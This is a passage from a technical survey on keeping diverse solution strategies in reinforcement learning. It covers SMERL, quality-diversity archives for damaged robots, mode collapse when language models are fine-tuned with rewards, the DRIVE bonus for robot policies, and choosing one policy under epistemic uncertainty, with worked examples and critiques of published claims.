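The repertoire helps most in the middle of the range of forces. At a force of 100, policy 5 is still the best, so there is no reason to switch. At 300, it is second worst. At 900, all five policies do so badly that the choice hardly matters.

Policy 3, the best under forces of 500 and 700, has the lowest return in training, at −133.1. The margin in these experiments was a tenth of the ordinary agent's return, so policy 3 fell outside it unless that agent scored below about −121. SMERL can still include such a policy because it withholds the diversity reward from weak policies but does not remove them. The −133.1 may be a fluke, though, as the same policy scored −79.1 with a low obstacle in its way.

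Hopper is the clearest example of several policies transferring better than one. Policy 1 had the highest return in training, 663.9, and policy 5 had 630.8, about 5% less. Under a force of 90, policy 1's return fell to 191.0, while policy 5's was 635.2. In HalfCheetah with obstacles, policy 5 was the best at every height tested, so the other four policies added nothing.

The force tests also go beyond the theory. Kumar and colleagues say that small disturbances meet the conditions of the MDP robustness set, but strictly, even a weak push on a joint changes the trajectories of every policy. An obstacle does not change the movement of a robot that already jumps high enough to clear it. The success under forces is therefore evidence that the method works in more cases than the theory covers, but it does not explain why.

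### Archives for damaged robots

A robot with a broken leg may need a gait that performed far below the best one when all its legs worked. Wan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity*, give the example of an agent that hops on its good leg when the other is damaged. A margin such as SMERL's would probably exclude hopping, because hopping earns much less reward than running on two legs.

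The MAP-Elites algorithm avoids this problem by comparing a policy only with others that behave similarly. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor and divides the range of each of its numbers into intervals, which produces a grid of cells. After testing a new policy, the algorithm stores it in the cell for its behaviour if that cell is empty, or replaces the policy already there if the new one has a higher return. A slow hop therefore stays in the grid unless the algorithm finds a better hop, however fast the robot can run.

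In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and others argued for using such archives on damaged robots. Grillotti and colleagues cite the paper as showing that policies with varied foot contact are very useful for recovering from damage.

The archive grows quickly with the number of legs. With ten intervals for each foot, it has 100 cells for a two-legged robot, 10,000 for a four-legged one and a million for a six-legged one. Many of the policies in it would fail any ordinary test of success. Before comparing archives with smaller populations, Hedayatian and colleagues discarded every policy that earned less than 10% of the best return on its task, or less than 25% for one robot that could earn a lot of reward by standing still.

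Filling the cells is also difficult for methods that follow the reward, because they keep returning to the same few high-scoring behaviours. Wan and colleagues add a bonus for any episode whose behaviour falls in an empty cell. The bonus drops to zero once the cell is full. On simulated walking robots, the bonus improved three methods that learn from demonstrations, in one case by up to 185%.

Grillotti and colleagues replace the archive with a single network, in a method called QDAC. The network receives a requested behaviour z, such as the share of time each foot should touch the ground, and training maximises

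(1 − λ)V − λ‖(1 − γ)ψ − z‖

V is the expected return, and the second term is the distance between the requested behaviour and the one the policy produces. The weight λ rises when this distance is too large and falls when it is small enough. Like MAP-Elites, this method sets no minimum return, so a request to walk backwards produces the best backward walk even if the task is to go forwards.

The researchers then changed the environment and tested each method's best policies without further training. They ran each experiment ten times. In the table, QDAC-MB is a version of QDAC that also learns a model of the environment, PPGA and DCG-ME are archive methods, and DOMiNO is the method of Zahavy and colleagues.

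| Robot and change | Result |
|---|---|
| Humanoid, hurdles | QDAC-MB cleared higher hurdles than any other method |
| Humanoid, failing motor in the left knee | PPGA did better than QDAC, but QDAC still earned over 5,000 with the motor completely disabled |
| Four-legged robot, changed gravity | QDAC did not adapt; QDAC-MB came slightly behind PPGA and DOMiNO |
| Two-legged robot, changed friction | PPGA and DCG-ME came marginally ahead of QDAC |

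No method did best on every test. QDAC succeeded with the disabled knee but failed under changed gravity, which fits the argument of Kumar and colleagues. A gait that barely uses the left knee loses little when that knee stops working, whereas gravity acts on every gait. But PPGA and DOMiNO coped with new gravity better than QDAC did, so a repertoire can sometimes handle a change that affects every policy.

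### Holding the return steady

SMERL switches its diversity reward on and off, with a fixed weight c that someone has to choose. DOMiNO, by Zahavy and colleagues, adjusts the balance between task reward and diversity during training. The first policy in the set is trained only on the task reward, and every other policy must reach at least a fraction α of the first policy's return. The weight on a policy's task reward rises when its return is below this threshold and falls when its return is above it, which gives diversity more influence.

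The diversity reward pushes each policy away from its nearest neighbour in the set, with distance measured by the features of the states the policies visit. Zahavy and colleagues also tried a version that pushes policies apart when they are closer than a chosen distance and pulls them together when they are farther apart. This lets a designer aim for moderate diversity instead of the maximum.

When a simulated two-legged robot had to stand, the average return depended on α and hardly at all on the number of policies. Lowering α made the set more diverse because it allowed more ways of standing. In larger sets, policies were closer to their nearest neighbours because more of them had to fit into the same range of behaviour. When task and diversity were instead given a fixed weighting, a small change in the weight could take the set from all diversity to none.

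To test adaptation, they trained ten policies with α = 0.9 and then disturbed the robot in five ways, including motor failure. They ran each policy for ten episodes, then scored the best one over forty more. Under small disturbances, the chosen policy did about as well as a single policy from ordinary training. Under large ones, its return was 1.5 to 2 times as high, averaged over 20 training runs. Some of this advantage may again come from picking the best of ten, and the higher return may still be low in absolute terms.

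Zahavy and colleagues' test is stronger than SMERL's in one respect, because they chose their settings using only return and diversity in the original environment. Kumar and colleagues tried twelve combinations of SMERL's ε and c and kept the one that worked best on HalfCheetah with an obstacle, which was one of the test conditions. They used the same values for every other robot and disturbance, so this tuning can't explain most of their results, but they did need an example of a changed environment to choose the values. The settings also matter a good deal. When Zahavy and colleagues combined SMERL's switch with their own diversity reward, the best weight for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes.

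### When diversity harms training

More diversity is not always better, even before the environment changes. In *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026) studied groups of policies that train together and share experience. One policy, the leader, is the only one meant for use after training. Five followers explore for it, and the six policies divide 24,576 simulated environments between them.

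The leader can't use the followers' experience as it stands, because they choose actions with different probabilities. It has to weight each action by

w = π_leader(a | s) / π_follower(a | s)

The weights are all near 1 when two policies are alike, but when the policies differ greatly, a few actions get very large weights and most get weights near zero. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how much this unevenness reduces the useful data. Four samples with equal weights count as four, but four with weights 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as about 1.2.

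Shitanda and colleagues prove that this loss grows with the average of |1 − w|. That average is twice the total variation distance, the measure that McKee and colleagues used to compare agents' actions, provided that the follower sometimes takes every action the leader might take. The variance of w is at least the square of the average, so for a distance D between leader and follower,

effective share of the follower's samples ≤ 1 / (1 + 4D²)

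approximately. When D is 0.5, at least half of the follower's experience is wasted.

They also show that the bias from clipping can increase. PPO, the learning method they use, clips by ignoring further gains from actions whose weights are too far from 1, and the upper bound on the resulting error rises as the policies become more different. This result is weaker than the one about sample size, because the error may not reach the higher bound.

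CPO keeps each follower policy close to the leader by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The comparison with SAPG, which uses the same arrangement without the penalty, covers six tasks for simulated robot hands and averages results over five runs.

| Task | SAPG | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Turning an object, Shadow hand | 12,882 | 13,762 |
| Turning an object, Allegro hand | 11,989 | 14,421 |
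| Regrasping, hand on an arm | 37.20 | 37.44 |
| Reorienting an object, hand on an arm | 38.79 | 43.75 |
| Throwing, hand on an arm | 22.51 | 21.69 |
| Reorienting an object, two arms | 5.11 | 35.30 |

CPO did better on four tasks, and the differences in regrasping and throwing were not statistically significant. Partway through training with the Shadow hand, SAPG's effective sample size was 2.2% of the total, while CPO's was between 76% and 94%, depending on the strength of the penalty. Removing the penalty made learning worse on both tasks tested, which supports the paper's explanation.

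CPO also rewards followers that a discriminator can identify, much as SMERL does, but this reward made little difference. In the best-tuned runs on the two tasks without an arm, the discriminator did no better than chance at telling the six policies apart, which would be a failure by SMERL's criterion.

The two results are compatible because the policies serve different purposes. A follower supplies data to the leader, and data from a very different policy is hard to use. A policy in a repertoire has to work when the others do not. Shitanda and colleagues did not test any policy in a changed environment, so their results don't show that a finished repertoire should consist of similar policies. Their proof also doesn't apply directly to SMERL, which trains with SAC, because SAC learns from old experience without these weights. On simple walking tasks, a method that trained its agents separately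 learned faster than CPO, which the researchers take as a sign that broad exploration can help when the task is easy.

Hedayatian and colleagues ran into a different problem with RePPO, which trains a population of policies with PPO and pushes apart those that behave alike. Their initial objective sums the policies' returns and subtracts a penalty for each similar pair, which is larger when both returns are high. Suppose four policies behave identically and each has return f. Their returns sum to 4f, but there are six pairs, each penalised by f, so the total is 4f − 6f = −2f. The total then rises when the policies get worse at the task. In practice this made training extremely unstable, and the policies often could not recover. The researchers fixed this by always giving the task reward its full weight and limiting the strength of the push.

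### What a repertoire costs

Diverse policies get lower returns on average, but this matters little if the agent can choose among them. In the valley, an agent that knows both the bridge and the road still takes the bridge when nothing has changed. In RePPO's tests on four simulated robots, with 32 policies for each, encouraging different behaviour lowered the average return, most visibly on HalfCheetah, where some policies learned slower gaits. But the best policy in each population stayed close to the best from 32 separate runs of ordinary PPO with the same total training.

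Diversity can even improve the best policy. In the video game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, every policy from ordinary PPO patrolled near the sea floor. RePPO pushed some policies towards the surface, and in four of five runs the best one operated just below the surface and outscored every ordinary policy. These experiments show that a diverse set of policies can be trained with little or no loss of performance, but they measured performance only in the training environment and so did not test transfer.

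Choosing the margin ε is harder. A larger margin admits more policies and, in theory, covers more environments. But when Kumar and colleagues compared margins of 10%, 20% and 30% of the ordinary agent's return on HalfCheetah, 10% gave the most robust set of policies. A likely reason is that the agent had room for only five policies, so with a larger margin, one that was easy to distinguish but poor at the task could take the place of a better one. If the margin is too small, though, the agent may never learn the policy that the new environment requires. The right margin depends on how far below the best training return that policy scored in training, which the designer doesn't know.

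Kumar and colleagues leave the number of policies open. If trials are free and perfectly informative, adding a policy to a repertoire never lowers its value, though the policy may add nothing, as the path did. Real trials are noisy, so an extra policy can lower the repertoire's value. Suppose that in the new environment one policy succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, and the agent tries each once, then picks the more successful one, or picks at random if they tie. It picks the better policy with probability 0.65, so its expected success rate is 79.5%, compared with 90% if it had kept only the better policy. With ten trials of each, it picks the better policy about 95% of the time.

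The number of trials therefore grows with the size of the repertoire and the randomness of the environment. SMERL used five episodes, one for each policy, and DOMiNO used a hundred. Trying every policy in an archive of a thousand cells would take at least a thousand episodes, and on a real robot any of them might cause more damage. An agent with a large archive has to learn from each trial which policies to skip. If a robot has just fallen over while using a gait that puts most of its weight on the front left leg, other gaits that do the same are poor candidates, and a descriptor based on foot contact identifies them without another trial.

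## Diversity among successes when large models are fine-tuned

Most of the agents described so far began training with no skill. A large pretrained model can often do a task some of the time, and by more than one method, before reinforcement learning begins. Further training makes it more reliable but may also remove some of these methods.

### Fine-tuning with rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can be seen as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. Developers first train a *base model* to predict a huge collection of text. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model then writes several answers to each of many problems, and a program rewards the correct ones. The program checks mathematics by comparing the final answer with a known one, and checks code by running tests. The reward depends only on the result,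 so two correct solutions that use different methods receive the same reward.

A common training method, GRPO, compares a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more probable.

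Robot models can go through a similar process. A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements. It usually learns first by imitating demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). It then attempts the task and receives a reward for completing it.

In both cases the result is a single policy that acts partly at random. Unlike SMERL's policies, it has no input for selecting a solution, so its alternative solutions appear only when its behaviour varies between attempts.

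### Success in k attempts, and kinds of success

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its problems. *Coverage* is the number of different kinds of success that the policy reaches in k attempts, so it depends on what counts as a different kind.

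Suppose policy A succeeds on 90% of attempts, always in the same way. Policy B succeeds on 60%, split evenly among three ways, one of which is A's. Then a change in the environment disables A's way and leaves the other two unaffected.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt in training | 90% | 60% |
| Pass@5 in training | 99.999% | 99.0% |
| Average number of ways reached in five attempts | 1.0 | 2.0 |
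| Success per attempt after the change | 0% | 40% |
| Pass@5 after the change | 0% | 92% |

In training, A has the higher pass@k for every k, so pass@k gives no hint that B is the safer policy. Coverage does.

Whether B is the better choice depends on how likely the change is and how many attempts the agent gets. With a single attempt, B has the higher overall chance of success only if the probability of the change is above 43%. With five attempts, 1.1% is enough. Extra attempts compensate for B's lower reliability, but they do nothing for A once its only way is gone. (This assumes that failures are cheap and that someone can recognise a success.)

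### Do base models solve more problems?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared fine-tuned models with their base models on mathematics, code and problems with images. The fine-tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its fine-tuned version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

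A simple case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of attempts, while the fine-tuned model solves six of them on 80% of attempts and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the fine-tuned model solves 48% of the problems on average and the base model 5%, but with 128 attempts per problem the base model solves 99.9% and the fine-tuned model 60%.

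During one training run, Yue and colleagues saw pass@1 on the training problems rise from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME24, a mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the fine-tuned model could. The base model also already assigned high probability to the fine-tuned model's answers, although that check covered only two problems. Making the fine-tuned model's choices as random as the base model's did not close the gap between the two models. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at every k tested.

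They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more efficient at finding some solutions it already had, but makes it lose others. They call the share of problems solved at least once "coverage". A model that solved every problem by the same method would have 100% coverage, so their results show that the model loses the ability to solve some problems, but not whether it loses methods for any one problem.

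The main reply is that pass@k rewards luck, since a model given a thousand attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

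They also offer a theoretical reason. Suppose correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β. If a share c of the model's attempts contain correct reasoning, then in a large group

average advantage of correct reasoning = (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive, and the corresponding figure for faulty reasoning, −c(α − β)/σ, is negative. With c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the two are about 1.0 and −0.43. So GRPO on average favours correct reasoning although it checks only the answer. However, the theorem treats all correct reasoning alike. A model that had lost every valid method except one would satisfy it just as well.

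Lucky answers probably don't explain the whole reversal. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found valid reasoning for 24 of 25. They found the same reversal in code, where guessing rarely passes the tests. But these hand checks were small, and Wen and colleagues cite a model by Chen and others that kept its lead on recent coding problems up to k = 1,024. Both papers test open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the result might differ for much larger models or longer training.

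### What a KL penalty preserves

Developers often try to limit the change by penalising a model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before fine-tuning. Training then maximises

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β (unrelated to the β above) sets the strength of the penalty. One might expect this to preserve the reference model's variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined the policy that maximises this objective exactly. For any two outputs y₁ and y₂ with rewards R₁ and R₂,

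π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R₁ − R₂) / β)

Small differences in reward therefore become enormous differences in probability when β is small. In the river valley, the bridge had a return of 0.90 and the road 0.86. If the reference policy takes them equally often and β = 0.001, a common setting, the best policy takes the bridge e⁴⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ times as often as the road. With β = 0.04, it takes the bridge only 2.7 times as often.

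In *mode collapse*, a policy concentrates on one kind of output. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that every action keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. In the valley with β = 0.001, the road has a probability of about four in a billion billion, which is above zero but so small that the agent would never take the road in practice.

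If two correct answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A method that the reference model used fifteen times as often as another remains fifteen times as common, so the penalty does not promote rare solutions.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model had favoured. Under the formula, the best policy would keep the base model's proportions of 1s and 2s, so the learning process must have added to the collapse unless the base model hardly ever produced a 2.

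Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the divergence used in training and proposes matching a target distribution within each group of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues find that a penalty in either direction can lead to a varied or a concentrated policy, depending on β and the rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the maximisation of expected return, which a KL penalty opposes but does not remove. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so it did not protect variety there.

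The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, MARA, changes the rewards. Among the outputs whose reward passes a threshold, it picks the one that the reference model finds most probable, z, and gives every other good output y the reward

R(z) + β ln(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

A rarer solution thus gets a larger reward, by exactly the amount needed to make all good outputs equally probable under the best policy. With MARA, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The threshold has the same role as the margin ε.

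Narrowing may eventually reduce accuracy too. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe long training runs in which accuracy rose and then abruptly fell. This happened under five training recipes, two of which had a divergence penalty. They attribute the fall to the loss of all but one strategy, meaning a group of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together. Their method, Mesh Learning, prompts the model to try several approaches to each problem and stops any one from dominating. It raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines. But another language model wrote the list of approaches used in training, so some of the gain may come from information supplied by that model rather than from variety.

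### Rewarding sets of attempts

Polychromic PPO, by Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, scores several attempts together. For a set of n attempts, the score is

average return of the set × diversity of the set

with both factors scaled between 0 and 1. In the experiments, the agent made eight attempts from each of certain states, and the program formed sets of four from them. Four successes that are all alike have a diversity near 0, so their score is near 0 as well. Two successes and two failures with a diversity of 0.8 score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

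Every attempt in a set receives the same learning signal, so a failed attempt can become more probable if it belongs to a set that is varied and partly successful. Hamid and colleagues intend this, because an unusual attempt that fails now may lead to a new solution later. But the policy may also learn unusual ways to fail.

The method was tested on two collections of small grid worlds, BabyAI and Minigrid, and on a set of puzzles called Algorithmic Creativity. It solved more of the environment configurations, achieved a much higher pass@k, and generalised better when the starting state changed a lot. To make repeated attempts from an earlier state, the method has to return the environment to that state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impractical on a physical robot. The theoretical result behind it also assumes a discount factor below 1/n, where n is the size of the set. For sets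 of four, that means below 0.25, far lower than the values used in ordinary training.

### Do robot models narrow as they improve?

Results differ for robot models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, fine-tuned two vision-language-action models, π₀ and π₀.₅, on simulated tasks from the ManiSkill3 collection. Success rose from 41% to 75% for π₀ and from 52% to 77% for π₀.₅. During training, the successful attempts became more varied even though attempts overall became more alike.

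Both can happen at once because the mix of successes and failures changes. Suppose pairs of successes have an average similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs of attempts average 0.5. When 41% of attempts succeed, about 17% of pairs consist of two successes, and the overall average is 0.55. If the success rate then rises to 75% and the average similarity between successes falls to 0.7, 56% of pairs consist of two successes and the overall average rises to 0.61. Diversity would appear to fall when measured over all attempts, even though the successes had become more varied.

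The researchers also let π₀ make up to 256 attempts from each of 32 starting conditions. Pass@k was much higher after reinforcement fine-tuning when k was small, and the gap narrowed as k grew. To measure coverage, they collected the successes from the model's 256 attempts before reinforcement fine-tuning, then measured how much of this collection a given number of new attempts matched. With few attempts, the fine-tuned model matched more of the collection than the model did before reinforcement fine-tuning.

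Two limitations of the measure weaken this evidence. A model that succeeds more often has more chances to match the reference collection in the same number of attempts, so part of its higher coverage reflects reliability rather than diversity. The collection also contains only the earlier model's successes, so the measure cannot detect a way of succeeding that the model discovered later.

### How DRIVE rewards unusual successes

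Li and colleagues then developed DRIVE, which gives a bonus to successes that differ from the policy's other attempts. It compares attempts in groups of eight, all at the same task and from the same starting condition.

Two attempts may make the same movements at different speeds, so comparing them step by step would exaggerate their difference. DRIVE uses the *global alignment kernel*, which considers every way of matching the two sequences while keeping each in order. The model's own visual and language features describe the scene at each decision, and κ(a, b) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between step a of one attempt and step b of the other. The kernel builds up a total G:

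G(a, b) = κ(a, b) × [G(a − 1, b) + G(a, b − 1) + G(a − 1, b − 1)]

with G(0, 0) = 1 and all other starting values 0. The three terms correspond to advancing the first sequence, the second, or both. The program divides the final total by the square root of the product of the two totals that result from comparing each attempt with itself, so identical attempts score 1.

For example, suppose one attempt passes through scenes X and Y, and another waits a step in X, so it passes through X, X and Y. If κ is 1 for identical scenes and 0 for X and Y, the total for the pair is 1. Comparing each attempt with itself gives totals of 1 and 3, so the similarity is 1/√(1 × 3), or about 0.58. An attempt that passed through Y and then X would have a similarity of 0 with the first. Under this kernel, a pause therefore lowers the similarity, but by less than a change of order does.

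The diversity of attempt i is

dᵢ = 1 − (average similarity to the other attempts in the group)

DRIVE rescales the diversity scores of the successes so that the least unusual success scores 0 and the most unusual scores 1. Failures also score 0. If three of the eight attempts succeed with diversities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, their rescaled scores are 0, 0.25 and 1. Each attempt's bonus is its rescaled score multiplied by a weight α of between 0.02 and 0.10, with a discount for the length of the episode. Because the scale is relative, the most unusual success can receive the full bonus even when all the successes are quite similar.

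### Does the bonus leave the best policies unchanged?

Li and colleagues claim to prove that every optimal policy for the original task is still optimal with the bonus, and the reverse. They rely on *potential-based reward shaping*, a technique from 1999 by Andrew Ng and others. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over an episode of L steps, almost everything cancels, and the discounted total is

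γᴸΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the final potential is zero, the agent's actions cannot affect this total, so they cannot affect which policies are best.

In DRIVE, the first potential is zero and the final one is the diversity score of a success. The total is therefore γᴸ times that score, which depends on what the agent did. The final state has no future value because the episode is over, but the published proof assumes that future value there falls by αΦ, which would cancel the bonus. The standard theorem also needs the potential to be a fixed function of the state, whereas DRIVE's potential depends on the other attempts in the group, and therefore on the policy.

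So the claim is false in general. Suppose one grip succeeds 95% of the time and another 90%, and only the second is unusual enough to earn the full bonus. With a reward of 1 for success and α = 0.1, and ignoring the discount, the first earns 0.95 on average and the second 0.90 × 1.1 = 0.99. The bonus gives the less reliable grip a higher average reward, at least until that grip stops being unusual.

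A weaker guarantee does hold. A policy with success rate p earns between p and (1 + α)p, so the policy that earns the most with the bonus must have a success rate at least 1/(1 + α) times the best possible, or about 91% of it for α = 0.1. Like the margin ε, this limits how much success the agent can give up for variety. If the claimed proof were correct, the bonus could change only how the agent learns, and would give it no lasting reason to prefer several solutions to one.

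### Results in simulation and on real robots

The researchers tested DRIVE on ManiSkill3, on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the conditions of the LIBERO tasks, and on two tasks from RoboTwin 2.0 (pressing a bell and pressing a stapler). The *out-of-domain* tests used conditions held out of training, such as new lighting, camera positions, objects or instructions. The table gives average success rates over the three benchmarks.

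| Training method | π₀, in-domain | π₀, out-of-domain | π₀.₅, in-domain | π₀.₅, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36.6% | 29.2% | 66.6% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning | 66.6% | 48.1% | 85.9% | 71.1% |
| More random actions | – | – | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| KL penalty | – | – | 87.1% | 71.4% |
| Clip-Higher | – | – | 85.3% | 72.6% |
| DRIVE | 69.3% | 53.4% | 88.2% | 73.1% |

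For π₀, DRIVE raised the out-of-domain average by 5.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Most of that gain came from the two RoboTwin tasks, where success rose by 9.3 points, compared with 2.0 on LIBERO-Plus. For π₀.₅ the gain was 2.0 points, and DRIVE beat Clip-Higher, a small change to PPO that lets the probability of a rewarded action rise further in one update, by only half a point. Clip-Higher did better than DRIVE on the ManiSkill3 out-of-domain tests. The averages have no error bars, and half a point could easily be due to chance differences between training runs. For π₀.₅, DRIVE also improved in-domain success slightly more than out-of-domain success, so the generalisation gap did not shrink.

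On a real two-armed robot, average success under changed conditions rose from 64.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 73.3% with DRIVE, or from 77 to 88 successes in 120 trials. Each method had 20 trials on each of two tasks under each of three changes (extra objects, a different table surface and different lighting).

If the trials are independent and both methods have the same true success rate, the best estimate of that rate is 165/240, or 0.6875. The standard error of the difference is then

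√(0.6875 × 0.3125 × (1/120 + 1/120)) ≈ 0.060

The observed difference is 0.092, so z = 0.092/0.060 ≈ 1.5. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to +21 points. The result is encouraging but compatible with no improvement, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size would require about 400 trials per method. The calculation also leaves out any variation between training runs.

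### Did diversity cause the gain?

Late in training on ManiSkill3, π₀.₅'s successes were more varied with DRIVE than with ordinary fine-tuning, and DRIVE did better out of domain at several checkpoints. Variety and performance rose together, but this does not show that one caused the other. Strengthening the incentive for diversity by doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 made little difference to success rates. When Li and colleagues gave the bonus to failures as well as successes, in-domain success was lower late in training. This supports restricting the bonus to successes, but they did not report the comparison out of domain.

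The tests don't fit the usual argument for a repertoire very well either. In the river valley, a second route helps because the first is blocked, but a new tablecloth or a dimmer lamp doesn't block any way of pressing a bell. The agent also had only one attempt at each test, so it couldn't try another solution if the first failed.

DRIVE may instead help by changing which situations the policy trains on. An agent that presses the bell in several ways sees more arm positions and more views of the table, and learns to succeed from them. Varied training data had a similar effect in the four-room experiments of Weltevrede and colleagues.

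Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would assign the same total bonus to randomly chosen successes. If that worked as well as DRIVE, the gain would not depend on rewarding unusual solutions. The second would disable the movement each policy uses most often, then measure pass@k and record which other movements succeed.

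## Choosing one policy for an environment not yet seen

Like the robot in those tests, an agent may get only one attempt at a task. Its designer then has to choose one policy before anyone knows what the new environment is like.

The policy most likely to be optimal does not always have the highest expected return. Suppose the delivery robot must commit to one route through the river valley before it sets out. The bridge is the best route when nothing has changed and when a rockfall has closed the road, so it is the best choice with probability 0.8. But its expected return is 0.72, while the road, which stays open in a flood, has an expected return of 0.774.

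### How limited training hides part of the task

The valley example included a list of conditions and their probabilities. An agent that has seen only some training levels has no such list, but Ghosh and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to supply one in principle. They begin with a prior distribution over the environments that might exist. Everything the agent observes in training, D, rules some of these out and leaves a posterior distribution P(M | D). Each M is an entire contextual MDP with many levels. The MDPs that remain possible all fit the training levels but differ on other levels.

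This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge about the environment. Training on more levels could reduce this uncertainty, but not the chance that a wheel slips.

A test episode then works like a game with a hidden card. At the start, chance picks one environment M from the posterior, and M stays the same until the episode ends. The agent sees the state of M but is never told which M it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this game the *epistemic POMDP*. A policy's expected return in it is

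J(π) = average over M drawn from P(M | D) of R_M(π)

If the prior is right, this equals the policy's expected return in the new environment. The proof takes only a few lines because the game is defined to make the two equal. This equality lets researchers apply established results about partially observable problems to generalisation.

Suppose a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a new zoo, using a map that gives their exact location. The robot observes everything in the usual sense, but the location is still partly hidden from it. It learned to read maps from a limited number of zoos, and several ways of reading fit all of those maps but disagree about the new one.

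A robot that could tell when its map reading was unreliable, and looked through windows only then, could do better than with either strategy alone. Suppose it is confident about 80% of new maps, and reads 99% of those correctly but only half of the others. Always following the map would succeed 89.2% of the time, always looking through windows 95%, and looking through windows only when not confident 98.2%. Ordinary training gives the robot no incentive to learn this combined strategy, because it is always confident in its reading in the training zoos.

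### Good policies that look wrong

In a partially observable problem, the best policy generally uses memory. Suppose the delivery robot can turn back at a flooded bridge and still arrive by the road, for a return of 0.80. If it remembers the flood, its expected return is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.88, almost as good as the 0.892 it could expect with free trials. Without memory, the robot gets back to the junction in the same state as before and sets off for the bridge again.

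If the agent has no memory, the best policy may have to act partly at random, because a random choice at the junction would at least break the loop.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still be a bad choice. In their construction, the agent can stay, which earns 0, or switch. For example, switching might earn 1 in environment A, which has a probability of 0.99, and −199 in environment B. "Always switch" is then optimal with probability 99%, but it loses 1 per step on average. Choosing at random loses half as much. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, because it compares only averages.

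A further example has a best action that is suboptimal in every possible environment:

| Action | Reward in A (probability 0.5) | Reward in B (probability 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The best memoryless policy always stays, although staying is optimal in neither A nor B. No combination of the two optimal policies produces it, because neither of them ever stays. The proof covers only memoryless policies, and in a long episode an agent that remembered its rewards could do better. It could try switch 1 once, learn from the reward which environment it was in, and earn 1 per step from then on. If the episode lasts a single step, memory doesn't help and staying is best.

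The zookeeper's windows are a similar case. In any particular zoo, a robot that could read the map correctly would do better to go straight to the otters. Looking through the windows makes sense only because the robot doesn't know which reading is correct.

### The guessing game

To test these ideas, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a reinforcement learning task. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten labels applies. After a wrong guess, it receives a reward of −1 and must guess again on the same picture, up to a limit of 20 guesses.

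An agent trained with DQN on 10,000 pictures learned their labels, so it didn't need a second guess on them. When it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same guess until time ran out. Two other agents did equally well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

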